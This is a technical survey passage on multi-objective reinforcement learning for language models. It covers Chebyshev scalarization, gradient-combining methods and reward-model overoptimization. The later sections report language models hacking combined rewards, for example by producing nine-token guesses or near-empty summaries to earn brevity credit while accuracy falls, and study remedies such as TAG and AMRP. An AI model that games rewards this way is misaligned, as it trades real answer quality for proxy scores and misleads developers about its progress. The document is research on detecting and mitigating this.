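In a weighted sum, a very high score on one objective can make up for a very low score on another. Chebyshev scalarization (also spelled Tchebycheff) doesn't allow this. It measures how far each average score J_i falls short of an ideal point z, whose coordinates are at least as high as the best attainable score on each objective. It then selects the policy that minimizes the largest weighted shortfall,

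max over i of w_i(z_i − J_i).

*Smooth Tchebycheff Scalarization for Multi-Objective Optimization* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) credits the rule to Bowman (1976) and to Steuer and Choo (1983), who studied decisions with several criteria.

### Why it can reach every point on the front

Any point J* on the Pareto front that is below z on every objective minimizes the largest weighted shortfall for some choice of weights, whether or not the front is convex. If each weight is proportional to 1/(z_i − J*_i), the weighted shortfalls of J* are all equal. A policy with a smaller maximum would then have a smaller shortfall than J* on every objective, so it would score higher on all of them. No such policy exists, because J* is on the front.

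On a plot of two objectives, points with the same weighted sum lie on a straight line, and the line for the highest achievable sum passes over any dent in the front. Points with the same largest weighted shortfall form a right angle, whose corner can reach into the dent.

No weighted sum selects response C = (0.4, 0.4) when A = (1, 0) and B = (0, 1) are also available, but Chebyshev scalarization can. With z = (1, 1) and equal weights, the largest weighted shortfall is 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 for both A and B and 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 for C, so it selects C.

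The rule can also select dominated policies. Suppose two policies average (0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.9). With the same z and weights, both have a largest weighted shortfall of 0.25, although the second dominates the first. The first may still be weakly Pareto optimal, meaning that no policy beats it on every objective. Lin and colleagues note that if there is only one minimizer, it must be on the front.

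The augmented Chebyshev rule breaks such ties by adding a small multiple of the total shortfall:

max over i of w_i(z_i − J_i) + ρ · Σ(z_i − J_i).

With ρ = 0.01, the two policies get 0.260 and 0.256, so the second wins. Any policy that dominated the winner would have a smaller total shortfall and no larger maximum shortfall, so the winner must be on the front. But ρ has to stay small, because the added term is an ordinary sum. Among A, B and C, C wins at equal weights only if ρ is below 1. If C scored (0.01, 0.01) instead, ρ would have to be below about 0.005.

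### Averaging before or after applying the rule

Because the rule isn't linear, it matters whether the developer applies it to a policy's average scores or to each response. With z = (1, 1) and equal weights, the two versions give:

| Policy | Average scores | Rule applied to the averages | Rule applied to each response, then averaged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always A | (1, 0) | 0.50 | 0.50 |
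| Always C | (0.4, 0.4) | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Coin flip between A and B | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0.50 |

Applied to averages, the rule selects the coin flip. Applied to each response, it selects C every time.

Hayes and colleagues distinguish these two goals. Researchers in multi-objective reinforcement learning call the first scalarized expected returns (the utility of the average return) and the second expected scalarized returns (the average of the returns' utility).

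The per-response version is easy to add to RLHF because it only replaces the reward with −max w_i(z_i − r_i) and leaves the rest of training, including the KL penalty, unchanged. If the starting policy gives A, B and C with equal probability and β = 0.1, the best policy gives C 79% of the time, compared with 16% under an equally weighted sum.

The version for average rewards keeps the original goal but gives the developer more control. If a model gives A with probability p and B otherwise, the two weighted shortfalls are w(1 − p) and (1 − w)p. They are equal when p = w, so a developer who wants A 70% of the time sets w to 0.7. If the model starts out giving A and B equally often, a KL penalty with coefficient β doesn't change the 70% rate until β exceeds about 0.83.

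This version doesn't reach any new trade-offs if all stochastic policies are available. The largest of several numbers is also the largest weighted average of them, so the rule amounts to a game:

min over π, max over u of Σ u_i w_i(z_i − J_i(π)),

where the multipliers u are non-negative and sum to one. The attainable scores form a convex set and the KL penalty is convex, so the minimax theorem guarantees a fixed u for which the Chebyshev optimum also maximizes a weighted sum. In the example with w = 0.7 and β = 0.1, it is the policy that a weighted sum would give with a helpfulness weight of 0.59 and β = 0.22. Chebyshev scalarization finds those settings automatically.

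Qiu and colleagues turn the game into an algorithm that alternates between updating the policy and the multipliers. For problems with finitely many states and actions, they prove that the algorithm takes on the order of 1/ε² episodes to reach an error of ε. A second algorithm explores once without preference weights and can then use the same data to compute a policy for any weights.

Language-model methods use different versions of Chebyshev scalarization. *Multi-objective Large Language Model Alignment with Hierarchical Experts* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2025) applies the rule to expected rewards, while Lu and Jiang compute their scalarized score for each response and then average the scores. The next section covers Lu and Jiang's comparison of nine training methods.

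Panacea computes each objective on a batch and then combines them, so its Chebyshev variant falls between the two. Batch size can change which policy is best. If every prompt offers A, B and C, the coin flip's expected largest shortfall is 0.375 in batches of two, because half of those batches contain the same response twice. This shortfall first drops below C's 0.3 in batches of 16.

### The smooth version

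The maximum has a kink wherever two weighted shortfalls are equal, and those are usually the points the developer wants. Near a kink, a small change in the policy can switch the whole update from one objective to another. Lin and colleagues replace the maximum with

μ log Σ exp( w_i(z_i − J_i) / μ ),

where the smoothing parameter μ works like a temperature. This value is never below the true maximum and never more than μ log m above it, with m objectives.

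Its gradient is a weighted sum of the objectives' gradients. The weight on objective i is its preference weight w_i multiplied by its share of the sum of the exponentials. If two objectives have weighted shortfalls of 0.35 and 0.15, the first objective's share is 88% at μ = 0.1 and 55% at μ = 1.

As μ approaches zero, the formula becomes the maximum rule. As μ grows, the formula minus μ log m approaches the plain weighted sum of the shortfalls divided by m. *Adaptive Smooth Tchebycheff Attention for Multi-Objective Policy Optimization* (2026) describes the same two limits for a version that maximizes scores. The table applies the formula to the three responses at equal weights, with μ log 2 subtracted:

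| μ | A or B | C | Winner |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Maximum rule | 0.500 | 0.300 | C |
| 0.1 | 0.431 | 0.300 | C |
| 0.5 | 0.310 | 0.300 | C |
| 1 | 0.281 | 0.300 | A or B |
| 10 | 0.253 | 0.300 | A or B |

Once μ reaches about 0.61, C is no longer optimal for any weights. Lin and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, every point on the front is optimal for some weights when μ is below a threshold. If the front is convex, this holds for every μ. They also prove that the smooth rule's minimizers are on the front whenever all weights are positive, so the rule doesn't need the added sum.

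Smoothing does weaken the control that the rule gives over averages. For a mixture of A and B without a KL penalty, the best probability of A is

p = w + μ log( w / (1 − w) ),

cut off at 0 and 1. With w = 0.7, this gives 71% at μ = 0.01 and 78% at μ = 0.1. At μ = 0.5 the model always gives A.

In return, training needs fewer steps. For convex problems, gradient methods need on the order of 1/ε² steps to come within ε of the optimum of the maximum rule, but only 1/ε with a well-chosen μ. Lin and colleagues also tested the rules on neural networks that learn several tasks at once, where such guarantees don't apply. The table gives the average percentage change in performance compared with training a separate network for each task:

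| Dataset | Equally weighted sum | Maximum rule | Smooth rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Indoor scenes, 3 tasks | +0.9 | −5.7 | +8.5 |
| Office objects, 3 image sources | −0.6 | −0.7 | +1.5 |
| Molecular properties, 11 tasks | −146 | −252 | −58 |

The maximum rule did worse than the weighted sum on all three datasets, even though it can reach more trade-offs. The smooth rule did better than both. However, no single value of μ was best across five engineering design problems. These tests used supervised learning with exact gradients of the losses. Reinforcement learning has to estimate its gradients from sampled responses, which adds noise.

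### Evidence from language models

Li and colleagues use a smooth Chebyshev rule in a system called HoE. HoE freezes a language model and several low-rank adapters, each specialized in one objective or a mixture of objectives, and trains only the small routers that combine them. For three objectives on Llama-2-7B, this leaves about 8 million trainable parameters.

The routers train with PPO on a weighted sum of the objectives' advantages. After each batch, the method updates the multiplier u_i of every objective:

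log u_i ← log u_i + α w_i(z_i − J_i).

Objectives with larger weighted shortfalls thus gain influence. If the weighted shortfalls stay at 0.35 and 0.15 and the step size α is 0.1, the first objective's multiplier doubles relative to the second's in about 35 updates. Because the multipliers accumulate over many batches, they depend less on which responses are in any one batch.

Li and colleagues compared this rule with a weighted sum and report that the weighted sum often pushed the policy to the ends of the front and made training unstable, while training with the Chebyshev rule stayed stable and covered the whole front. They show this in a plot without numerical scores. The result fits the theory for average scores, where it is hard to settle on a mixture with a weighted sum even if the front has no dents.

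Li and colleagues give non-convex regions of the Pareto front as their reason for using Chebyshev scalarization, but their results don't show that the front had any. They describe HoE's fronts as "smooth and convex" and treat multi-objective RLHF, which uses weighted sums, as the theoretical upper bound. HoE's lead over other methods can't count as evidence for Chebyshev scalarization either. When they tested individual components, adding one router brought modest gains, while adding one more adapter, made by merging existing models without training, brought substantial gains.

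In the Panacea experiments covered earlier, the Chebyshev rule had a slightly lower hypervolume than the weighted sum. This is only weak evidence against the Chebyshev rule, since hypervolume doesn't measure control, but it gives no sign of a large region of the front that only the Chebyshev rule could reach.

*Barriers to Pareto Steerability in Preference-Conditioned LLM Alignment* makes a stronger claim, reporting two recurring problems in models that take preference weights as input, again for helpfulness and harmlessness. The first is an "optimization gap", where conflicting gradients lead to fragmented behaviour across the weights. The second is a "geometric gap", where weighted sums cannot recover non-convex regions of the front. Fixing only one was not enough in these experiments, so the study evaluates a framework that combines meta-learning (training a model to adapt quickly) with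 a scalarization that accounts for the front's shape.

The two gaps are hard to tell apart, because even a perfectly trained policy can jump between a few behaviours on a convex front. An improvement from a nonlinear rule would not show which gap was present, since the rule also makes it easier to stop between two extremes. Proving that the front has a dent would still require finding a model that no other model dominates and that lies below the line between two others.

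### Evidence from a simulated city

Fronts with known dents are easier to build in a simulator. *GraphAllocBench* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is a city-planning environment in which an agent assigns limited resources, such as water and labour, to competing demands. The designer chooses the objective functions, which determine the shape of the front. The baseline agent takes the preference weights as input and trains with PPO on a smooth Chebyshev reward.

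Jiang and colleagues compared the PPO agent with three other methods over five random seeds. Pareto Set Learning had the highest hypervolume on most problems. The PPO agent had the largest share of solutions that none of its other solutions dominated, and it was the most robust on the hardest problems with non-convex fronts or sparse rewards. They write that the smooth Chebyshev rule handles non-convex fronts better than weighted sums do, but in their main experiments they don't test the same PPO agent with a weighted sum.

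The agent still struggled when the front was both non-convex and discontinuous, although Chebyshev scalarization can in theory reach points on such a front. In one problem, one objective gives no reward until production exceeds five units. The agent often produced too few units, which used up resources for no reward. Many of its solutions scored zero on that objective and differed only on the other, although at most one of them could be on the front.

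This kind of reward may be especially difficult for a Chebyshev rule. If the agent is at three units, the neglected objective has the largest shortfall, but producing one more unit doesn't reduce it. Under the maximum rule, the agent then gets no signal from small changes in production, while a weighted sum would still reward progress on the other objective. Smoothing restores some of that signal.

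Tasks with many steps also pose a problem, because applying a nonlinear rule at each step and adding the results isn't the same as applying it to the total. Suppose an agent can collect (1, 0) and then (0, 1), or (0.4, 0.4) twice. The first plan totals (1, 1) and dominates the second, which totals (0.8, 0.8). With z = (1, 1) at each step and weights of 0.5, the shortfalls add up to 1.0 for the first plan and 0.6 for the second, so training would favour the worse plan. Language models avoid this if the reward models score only complete responses.

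### Choosing the ideal point

Unlike a weighted sum, Chebyshev scalarization requires z, the best attainable score on each objective, as well as weights. Estimating z can take a separate training run per objective, and an estimate that is too high or too low changes the trade-off that a given set of weights produces.

In the earlier mixture of A and B, with the rule applied to averages, the best probability of A equals w when z = (1, 1). Raising the ideal point to (2, 2) changes this probability to 3w − 1, so the model always gives A once w reaches 2/3. With z = (11, 11), the model goes from never giving A to always giving it as w rises from 0.476 to 0.524. Setting the ideal point far too high therefore brings back the sudden jump that makes weighted sums hard to control.

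If z is too low, the effect of the weights can reverse. With z = (0, 0), both scores are above z, and a larger weight magnifies an objective's surplus, so the rule improves the other objective instead. At w = 0.7, the model gives A 30% of the time instead of 70%. This could happen if a developer set z to a modest target and the model later exceeded it. Li and colleagues describe their z as the desired level of performance, so to avoid this, it would have to stay above what the model can achieve.

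Reward models make the choice harder, because the zero point of their scores is arbitrary and can differ between prompts. This doesn't affect a weighted sum, but it can change which response is best under a Chebyshev rule applied to each response. If a reward model adds 0.5 to every helpfulness score for the prompt with A, B and C, and z stays at (1, 1), the largest weighted shortfalls at equal weights become:

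| Response | New scores | Largest weighted shortfall |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | (1.5, 0) | 0.50 |
| B | (0.5, 1) | 0.25 |
| C | (0.9, 0.4) | 0.30 |

B now beats C, although no annotator's preferences have changed.

The units matter too, as they do in a weighted sum, because the reward that varies most will usually have the largest shortfall. *Adaptive Smooth Tchebycheff Attention* addresses both problems by rescaling each return to between 0 and 1, using the lowest and highest values seen so far, and by setting every coordinate of z to the same number above 1. The scale then depends on extreme results. If returns have ranged from 0 to 10, a return of 8 becomes 0.8. After a single lucky return of 20, it becomes 0.4, and training shifts towards that objective even though the policy hasn't got any worse at it.

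### Training driven by the worst objective

The maximum rule applies the whole update to the objective with the largest weighted shortfall. When two objectives have nearly equal weighted shortfalls, noise in the scores can switch the update abruptly from one to the other. Li and colleagues say they smooth the multipliers because of these switches.

Chebyshev scalarization can also stop rewarding progress on one objective when another has a shortfall that training can't remove. Suppose harmlessness can't rise above 0.3, perhaps because its reward model gives even excellent answers low scores. With z = (1, 1) and equal weights of 0.5, the largest weighted shortfall can't fall below 0.35. Once harmlessness reaches 0.3, any helpfulness score from 0.3 upward gives that same value, so raising helpfulness from 0.3 to 0.9 doesn't improve the objective. The augmented and smooth rules restore a small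 incentive to raise it, and lowering the harmlessness coordinate of z to 0.3 restores the full incentive.

To make that correction, the developer has to know that 0.3 is the limit. During training, an objective that can't improve looks much like one that improves slowly, which does need the extra weight.

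## When training improves only the easier objectives

Training on several rewards can make a model worse at its hardest objective while the combined reward keeps rising. Lu and Jiang call this cross-objective interference. They say it occurs when one objective's score falls from its peak while another objective improves, provided the fall is larger than both the noise between evaluations and 15% of the score's range during training.

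### Nine methods on one mathematics task

Their main test used MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, with 300 for training and 100 for testing. A response could earn three rewards, each either 0 or 1:

- accuracy, if the final answer was right;
- clarity, if the response marked its final answer and showed its steps, for example as a numbered list;
- conciseness, if the response was shorter than the average of all responses written so far in training.

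The conciseness reward depends on the average response length. As responses get shorter, that average falls, so the model has to shorten them again to keep earning the reward. When Lu and Jiang trained a model on conciseness alone, its responses ended up about two tokens long.

The nine methods were an equally weighted sum, the smooth Chebyshev rule, a Lagrangian method that sets minimums for some objectives, the dynamic reward weighting covered earlier, PAMA, and four methods that work with gradients. On the base version of Qwen2.5-1.5B, accuracy started at 0.02. Under the weighted sum, it peaked at about 0.50 and ended at 0.36, averaged over three runs, while clarity rose to 0.99 and the average response shrank from 989 tokens to 113. Accuracy also fell at least 0.10 from its peak under every other method except PAMA, which never learned the task. On the instruction-tuned version, accuracy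 ended below its starting 0.48 under every method except PAMA, which barely changed the model.

Reinforcement learning can be unstable even with one reward, so Lu and Jiang also trained the base model on accuracy alone. Accuracy fell 0.06 from its peak to end at 0.535, compared with a drop of 0.14 under the weighted sum. Most of that larger drop therefore came from also training on the other two rewards.

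Qwen3-1.7B behaved differently under the same procedure. Seven of the nine methods improved all three objectives, and the model again learned nothing with PAMA. Only the weighted sum caused interference, and accuracy fell 0.20 from its peak. Results also differed among larger models. Accuracy fell from 0.67 to 0.51 on Qwen2.5-7B and from 0.74 to 0.51 on Ministral-8B, but rose from 0.31 to 0.80 on Qwen3-8B.

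The comparison across methods comes from single runs scored on 100 problems, so gaps of a few points mean little. Lu and Jiang also used the conciseness reward on all six datasets. On a programming test, programs shrank from 73 tokens to 19 and the share that passed fell from 0.565 to 0.424. On news articles, summaries shrank to about four tokens. The study is therefore mainly evidence about rewarding brevity. It provides little evidence about helpfulness and harmlessness, because on its one safety dataset the harmlessness score was already 0.999 before training.

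### Methods that compare gradients

MOC adapts Désidéri's 2009 multiple-gradient descent algorithm (MGDA), which moves along the shortest weighted average of the objectives' gradients.

Suppose a model has two parameters, and the directions that raise its two objectives fastest are (1, 0) and (0, 0.1). Nash-MTL, which treats the choice of weights as a bargaining problem, gives a different answer from MGDA:

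| Method | Weights | Gain on objective 1 | Gain on objective 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Equal weights | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.005 |
| Nash-MTL | 0.09, 0.91 | 0.09 | 0.009 |
| MGDA | 0.01, 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

MGDA makes the gains equal by giving 99% of the weight to the objective with the weak gradient. An objective that the model has nearly mastered also has a weak gradient, so MGDA can give most of the weight to an objective with little room to improve. This may be why accuracy on the base Qwen2.5 model fell the most under MGDA, dropping 0.42 from its peak.

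The other two gradient-level methods are GradNorm and FAMO. GradNorm adjusts the weights until each objective's gradient reaches a target length, which is greater for objectives that have progressed less. FAMO compares each objective's loss before and after a step and moves weight towards the objectives that improved least.

Many multi-objective training methods address gradients that point in opposing directions. Lu and Jiang measured the angles between gradients on three models and found almost no opposition. The cosines of these angles were mostly non-negative and approached zero as training went on. Accuracy can thus fall without the kind of conflict these methods address.

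GAPO (gradient-adaptive policy optimization), presented at the ACL conference in 2025, also combines gradients, which requires one backward pass per objective. Lu and Jiang discuss GAPO but do not include it in their comparison.

### PAMA's shortcut

PAMA, which He and Maghsudi (2025), in *Pareto Multi-Objective Alignment for Language Models*, introduced, avoids that cost by working with each response's advantages, as MOC does. Write A_i for the advantage on objective i. For one response, the length of the combined gradient is at most

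|c₁A₁ + ... + cₘAₘ| × (a factor common to all objectives),

where the weights c are non-negative and sum to one. PAMA minimizes the first factor, which has a simple solution. If some advantages are positive and others negative, the minimum is zero. If all have the same sign, it is the advantage closest to zero. He and Maghsudi estimate that with ten objectives and ten billion parameters this takes about 10 operations, while MGDA needs about 10¹².

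PAMA also replaces negative advantages with zero, to make training more stable. If the formula is applied to one response at a time, the result is drastic:

| Advantages | After removing negatives | Strength of the update |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.6 and 0.4 | 0.6 and 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 0.6 and −0.3 | 0.6 and 0 | 0 |
| −0.2 and 0.5 | 0 and 0.5 | 0 |

PAMA updates the model only on responses that do better than expected on every objective. If a response to one prompt has advantages of 0.6 and 0 on two objectives, and a response to another prompt has advantages of 0 and 0.5, making both responses more likely would improve both objectives, but PAMA would not update the model on either response.

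He and Maghsudi prove that PAMA converges to a Pareto stationary point, where some weighted average of the objectives' gradients is zero. The example doesn't meet that condition, because PAMA gets its zeros by weighting the objectives differently for each response. Their derivation leaves out the average over responses, and a version that averaged the advantages first would behave differently. Even a true Pareto stationary point is not always on the Pareto front.

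In He and Maghsudi's own experiments, PAMA beat a weighted sum and a faster approximation of MGDA. They trained GPT-2 to write long, positive film reviews, GPT-2 XL to be funny and long-winded, and Llama-2-7B to be harmless and long-winded. One of the two objectives was always length, which is easy to increase and need not conflict with the other.

Lu and Jiang's task was much harder for a method of this kind. Each reward was either 0 or 1, so few responses may score above expectation on all three. Once every response earns a particular reward, none can score above expectation on it. Lu and Jiang also used different reinforcement learning algorithms from the one PAMA was built on. Any of these differences could explain PAMA's failure to learn, and neither study isolates their effects.

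### When a small step raises an objective

Lu and Jiang derive a rule for which objectives a single training step will improve. Let s(y) be the combined score of response y. A training step with a KL penalty changes the policy to

π⁺(y) = π(y) · exp( εs(y) ) / Z,

where ε is the step size. For small ε, exp(εs) is about 1 + εs and Z is about 1 + εs̄, where s̄ is the average combined score. The new policy is therefore approximately

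π⁺(y) ≈ π(y) · [ 1 + ε(s(y) − s̄) ].

Multiplying by the reward r_i(y) and adding up over all responses gives

change in J_i ≈ ε · Cov(r_i, s).

An objective improves if responses with high combined scores also tend to score well on that objective, and it gets worse if they tend to score badly. With several prompts, the covariance is averaged over them. For a weighted sum, it splits into

Cov(r_i, s) = w_i Var(r_i) + the sum of w_j Cov(r_i, r_j) over the other objectives j.

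The first term is never negative, so an objective can decline only if its reward is negatively correlated with at least one other reward. If the model earns a reward of 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, the reward's variance is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when p is 50% and about 0.01 when p is 1%. Rarely earned rewards therefore have little variance to offset a negative correlation.

Lu and Jiang illustrate this with two responses. Suppose (with invented numbers) that one is a correct solution in long, unstructured prose and the other is a short, neatly numbered wrong answer. The first earns only the accuracy reward and the second earns the other two, so with equal weights their combined scores are 1/3 and 2/3. If the model starts by giving the wrong answer 20% of the time and ε = 0.3, the formula gives:

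| Step | 0 | 1 | 10 | 20 | 50 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.03 |
| Combined score | 0.40 | 0.41 | 0.47 | 0.55 | 0.66 |
| Covariance of accuracy with the combined score | −0.053 | −0.057 | −0.080 | −0.076 | −0.009 |

The rule predicts a loss of 0.3 × 0.053 = 0.016 in the first step, and the exact loss is 0.0165. By step 50 the covariance is close to zero because the model almost never answers correctly. A small covariance can therefore mean that the model has already lost most of its accuracy. Accuracy would have risen instead if it had carried more than half the weight.

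The experiments only partly support the rule. On IFEval, a test of instruction following, the helpfulness reward had a negative covariance with the combined score on 42% of training prompts. Helpfulness fell by 0.04 while the instruction-following score rose by 0.19. On MATH-500, however, accuracy fell far below its peak even though negative covariances occurred on fewer than 1% of prompts.

Lu and Jiang attribute this mismatch to the rule covering only one step. That explanation is incomplete, since small gains at every step should add up. The mismatch may also arise because the covariances come from training problems and the accuracy from test problems. With only 300 training problems, the model may have learned short answers to those problems, which didn't help on new ones.

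### Raising a weight before the objective declines

COVER, Lu and Jiang's own method, turns the rule into a controller. It starts with equal weights and does the following after each batch:

1. Compute the covariance between each reward and the advantages of the responses.
2. Average it with earlier batches to reduce noise.
3. If this average is below a target, multiply the objective's weight by an amount that grows with the shortfall. Otherwise leave the weight alone.

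They tested several targets for accuracy on the base Qwen2.5-1.5B model, with three runs each:

| Target | Final share of weight on accuracy | Final accuracy | Conciseness | Tokens per response |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 (weighted sum) | 33% | 0.358 | 0.959 | 116 |
| 0.10 | 34% | 0.352 | 0.968 | 108 |
| 0.20 | 46% | 0.389 | 0.946 | 118 |
| 0.30 | 61% | 0.383 | 0.863 | 142 |
| 0.40 | 74% | 0.435 | 0.859 | 189 |

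The covariance usually stayed between 0.05 and 0.16, and targets within that range made no difference. It could not reach targets of 0.20 or above, so with those targets COVER raised the weight on accuracy at every step, and the covariance determined only how fast the weight rose. The best result, 0.435, recovers a little under half of the gap between the weighted sum and training on accuracy alone. Lu and Jiang acknowledge that COVER protects accuracy by sacrificing conciseness, so it changes the trade-off rather than improving every objective.

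A fixed weight of 74% on accuracy would be the obvious comparison, but COVER was compared with fixed unequal weights only on IFEval. The best target also depends on the model. On Qwen2.5-7B, only a target of 0.10 reliably reduced the drop and also finished above the weighted sum. COVER didn't prevent the news summaries from collapsing. The collapse began within ten steps, before the weights had changed much.

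### Rewards that are easier to earn

Li, Woo and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Reward Hacking*, give a theoretical account of why training drifts towards the easier reward. Their model has one prompt, three possible actions and two rewards of 0 or 1. The chance η that one response can earn both rewards and the chance ρ that an honest attempt succeeds otherwise determine the results. With η = 0.1 and ρ = 0.9, and with brevity as the easy reward, the average scores are:

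| Action | Correctness | Brevity | Sum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Guess briefly | 0.10 | 1.00 | 1.10 |
| Solve the problem | 0.91 | 0.10 | 1.01 |

A rule for combining rewards is symmetric if swapping the two rewards never changes the result. Li and colleagues consider symmetric rules under which earning either reward is better than earning neither, and earning both is at least as good as earning one. They prove that if η and ρ are below 1, GRPO training with any such rule eventually makes the model always guess, even if it starts out mostly solving the problem. The proof replaces random updates with their averages and leaves out the KL penalty.

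Guessing has the higher sum in the table, so training finds the best action for the given reward. Both guessing and solving are on the Pareto front. Choosing to guess counts as hacking only if the true goal values correctness more than this reward does, and a weighted average that reflected that goal would favour solving. The model also has no action that is reliably both correct and brief. An action that earned both rewards 60% of the time would have a sum of 1.2, which is higher than the sum for either guessing or solving.

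Unequal weights have a separate problem under GRPO, which divides advantages by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Suppose eight responses to a hard problem are all wrong and only one is short. The short response gets an advantage of 2.65 whether brevity has a weight of 0.5 or 0.01, because the weight cancels. Lowering the weight on brevity therefore doesn't weaken the push towards short guesses on problems the model can't yet solve.

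As a remedy, Li and colleagues propose trust-anchored gating (TAG), which selects one reward as the anchor and counts the others only if a response earns the anchor reward. With correctness as the anchor and their default settings, a wrong answer gets 0 at any length, a correct long answer gets 0.5 and a correct short one gets 1. In their three-action model, TAG makes GRPO converge to solving whenever ρ is above 0 and η is below 1. TAG resembles the conditional length reward that improved GDPO's results earlier.

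They trained Qwen3-4B on mathematics with a brevity reward for answers under 200 tokens. Pass@4 is the share of problems for which at least one of four sampled answers is correct:

| Reward | Pass@4 | Tokens per answer | Correct and short |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correctness only | 0.634 | 310 | 0.118 |
| Equal sum | 0.220 | 9 | 0.207 |
| Weights of 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.213 | 9 | 0.200 |
| Lower of the two rewards | 0.219 | 9 | 0.205 |
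| TAG | 0.581 | 175 | 0.332 |

The model trained on an equal sum of the correctness and brevity rewards gave nine-token guesses. These score higher on that sum than the answers of the model trained on correctness alone. The guesses earn about 1.21 per answer, 1 for brevity and 0.21 for correctness. The correctness-only model can't average more than 1.12, because only 11.8% of its answers earn both rewards and the rest earn at most 1. TAG kept most of the accuracy and produced the most answers that were both correct and short.

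Taking the lower of the two rewards, which an earlier section suggested for getting balanced responses, failed just as badly, even though this rule, like TAG, gives nothing for a short wrong answer. Unlike TAG, it gives no credit for a correct long answer, so the model has no incentive to learn to solve a problem first and shorten the solution later, and lucky guesses become the easiest way to earn the reward.

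To choose the anchor, TAG trains a copy of the model on each reward alone for 300 steps and picks the reward whose copy moved least from the original, measured by KL divergence per token. This selected correctness in every mathematics and programming test on the two smaller Qwen models. The idea is that training on a reward with an easy loophole quickly produces text unlike the original model's. But a reward that teaches the model nothing would also move it little, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that low drift doesn't guarantee that a reward reflects the true goal. A developer who already knows that correctness matters most can skip this step.

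### Better trade-offs that training missed

An equal sum that favours guessing is a badly chosen goal, but training can also fall short of the goal it was given. Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026) provide the clearest evidence of this in *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*. They trained Qwen3-4B on mathematics with equally weighted rewards for accuracy, format and length. Between steps 35 and 40, the total reward rose from 1.445 to 1.973 out of 3, while accuracy fell from 0.258 to 0.090.

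Yuan and colleagues trace this to two causes. One is that different sets of rewards can add up to the same total, an objection discussed earlier with GDPO. The other, which is more convincing, is what they call shortcut lock-in. Once nearly every response is short, well formatted and wrong, few groups contain a correct answer, so training rarely reinforces one.

Their method, AMRP, gives more weight to rewards that are lower than the others, vary more relative to their mean, or have stopped improving. They compared it with DRBO, an earlier method that adjusts the weights using either recent changes in reward or its current level. The scores are averages over three mathematics tests, on a scale of 0 to 100:

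| Method | Accuracy | Format | Length | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | 55.9 | 25.6 | 56.4 | 46.0 |
| Fixed equal weights | 37.5 | 94.4 | 94.2 | 75.4 |
| DRBO, recent changes | 51.2 | 95.6 | 95.5 | 80.7 |
| DRBO, current level | 43.5 | 97.0 | 96.9 | 79.2 |
| AMRP | 60.7 | 70.2 | 69.3 | 66.8 |

Both versions of DRBO beat fixed equal weights on all three objectives. They therefore also had a higher equally weighted average, which training with fixed weights was meant to maximize. The shape of the Pareto front can't explain why fixed weights missed this attainable improvement. AMRP had the best accuracy but gave up so much on format and length that its average was lower than with fixed weights, so it is weaker evidence of a missed improvement on this task. On ASQA, a test of answering questions with citations, however, AMRP beat fixed weights on both correctness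 (63.9 compared with 58.8) and citations (89.6 compared with 82.8).

Similarly, in Lu and Jiang's IFEval results, the model trained with equal weights averaged 0.77 over the three objectives, while one trained with weights of 0.55, 0.25 and 0.20 averaged 0.85. The comparison is imprecise because conciseness is measured against each run's own past responses, but the gap remains without conciseness.

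Adding a third response to the two-response example shows how this can happen. The new response is correct, short and neatly numbered, so it earns all three rewards and is the best response for any weights. Suppose the model initially gives this response once in 10,000 tries. With exact updates, accuracy falls from 80% to 8% by step 45, as the short wrong answer takes over, and then recovers to 92% by step 100. A developer who stopped at step 45 might conclude that accuracy and brevity conflict, although one response satisfies both. With eight sampled responses per step, there is only about an 11% chance that the best response appears in the first 20 steps. If it doesn't appear, training can't reinforce it directly.

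Lu and Jiang use a theorem to try to explain why some models escape such traps. Under the theorem, a small gradient guarantees that the combined score is close to its maximum if a certain constant, which grows with the odds of the best response, is positive. But they also assume that no token has a probability above 1 − δ, so the odds of any response with L tokens are at most 1/(Lδ). This limit makes the constant negative for every model that isn't already optimal. The theorem therefore can't explain why Qwen3 did better than Qwen2.5, although it remains plausible that training stalls when good responses are rare.

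A developer can check for this kind of failure by scoring all the trained models with the original run's weighted sum, which doesn't require knowing the shape of the front. If a model trained with other weights or another method scores clearly higher, the original run did not maximize that sum, and changing the scalarization may be unnecessary.

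## Pareto fronts measured with the reward models used in training

Many papers on multi-objective alignment measure their Pareto fronts with the same reward models used in training. If a new method's front lies further out, its models may be giving better answers or exploiting more of the reward models' errors, and the plot looks the same in both cases. This problem is separate from the one in the previous section, where the way rewards are combined can do harm even if each reward is sound.

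### How quality falls while the reward rises

The standard measurements of reward overoptimization come from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human labels would have cost too much, so they used a large reward model in place of people:

1. They treated the scores of a 6-billion-parameter reward model as the truth and called it the gold model.
2. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always preferring the one it scored higher.
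3. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of these labels.
4. They optimized a language model against one of the smaller reward models and tracked the gold score along the way.

For the last step they used either reinforcement learning or best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses and keeps the one with the highest reward. Under both, the training reward kept rising, while the gold score rose, peaked and then fell. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and set that model's gold score to zero. These curves fitted the gold score:

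best-of-n sampling: d(a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: d(a − b·log d)

The constant a determines the early gains, and b determines the later decline. Gao and colleagues chose the first formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

Larger reward models and more training data reduced overoptimization. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size were barely better than chance. The size of the language model mattered less. The gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence for a model with 1.2 billion parameters as for one with 6 billion.

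The KL penalty raised the training reward at a given KL divergence but not the gold score, so it gave no more protection than stopping early. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

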